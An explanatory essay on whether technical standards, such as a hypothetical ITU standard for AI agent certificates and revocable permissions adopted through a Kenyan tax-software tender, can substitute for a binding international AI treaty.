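Suppose the ITU's focus group on AI agents finishes its work and Study Group 17 turns the results into a standard in 2028. The standard requires each agent to have a digital certificate, a record of what its customer allows it to do, and a way for the customer to revoke that permission. No government objects, and the text becomes a Recommendation, which at this stage binds nobody.

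Kenya then decides to let companies use AI agents to file tax returns, and its tax authority invites bids for the software. The tender requires compliance with the 2028 standard. Kenya is fairly free to set such conditions because it has not joined the WTO's separate agreement on government purchasing. A local firm wins the contract with a product built on an American developer's model.

The contract binds the local firm, not the developer. If the firm can add the certificate and permission record with its own software, the developer doesn't have to change anything. But if an agent must stop within seconds when a customer revokes permission, and this requires changes to the developer's system, the firm would have to get the developer to promise those changes in a separate contract. If the developer broke that promise, the firm could sue, and the tax authority could cancel its contract with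 the firm.

The developer would probably decline if the changes cost $2 million and the Kenyan business brought in $500,000 of profit, because it would lose $1.5 million. If five countries of similar size required the same standard, total profit would be $2.5 million and the changes would be worth making. If each country wrote its own version, at $2 million each, the developer would decline all five. A shared standard lets smaller countries combine their purchasing power without negotiating a treaty.

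Once the developer had made the changes, it might offer them to customers everywhere, because maintaining two versions costs money. It might then mention the standard in the safety framework it publishes in California, its home state. If it promised in that framework to follow the standard, California could penalize it for a breach, even though the state had never required the standard.

The tax authority could check compliance by sending requests from agents with expired certificates and seeing whether the system rejected them.

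### Can standards replace a treaty?

Tomas Lamanauskas of the ITU said in July 2026 that binding global frameworks were out of reach for now. In their place, according to Stokel-Walker, he saw "national frameworks applied globally" and company policies that reach users wherever they live. Another ITU official, Bilel Jamoussi, argued at the same summit that standards are the most practical entry point for cooperation on AI governance because consensus has been so hard to reach.

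A binding treaty on AI is possible. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, began negotiating the first one in 2022. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) notes that the talks took roughly two years and that countries outside Europe can join. But the treaty concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it lets governments choose how to address risks from private companies. It doesn't require a developer to run a particular test before releasing a model. So Lamanauskas's view is reasonable if he meant a worldwide treaty with specific duties for developers.

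Jamoussi's argument is strongest for technical matters where companies need a common method, such as certificates or the format of an incident report. It is weaker on how much danger is acceptable, which governments would still have to settle among themselves. As an ITU official, Jamoussi also has an interest in promoting standards as the answer.

AI companies made a similar argument at a G7 meeting in mid-2026, where their executives proposed sharing some oversight responsibilities with governments through a common standards framework. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) supports the idea if governments and civil society take part and the results are enforceable. The G7 includes the United States but not China, so such a framework might cover the leading American developers while leaving out their Chinese competitors. Both countries belong to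 the ITU, but it would still need national regulators or large customers to enforce whatever its members agreed.
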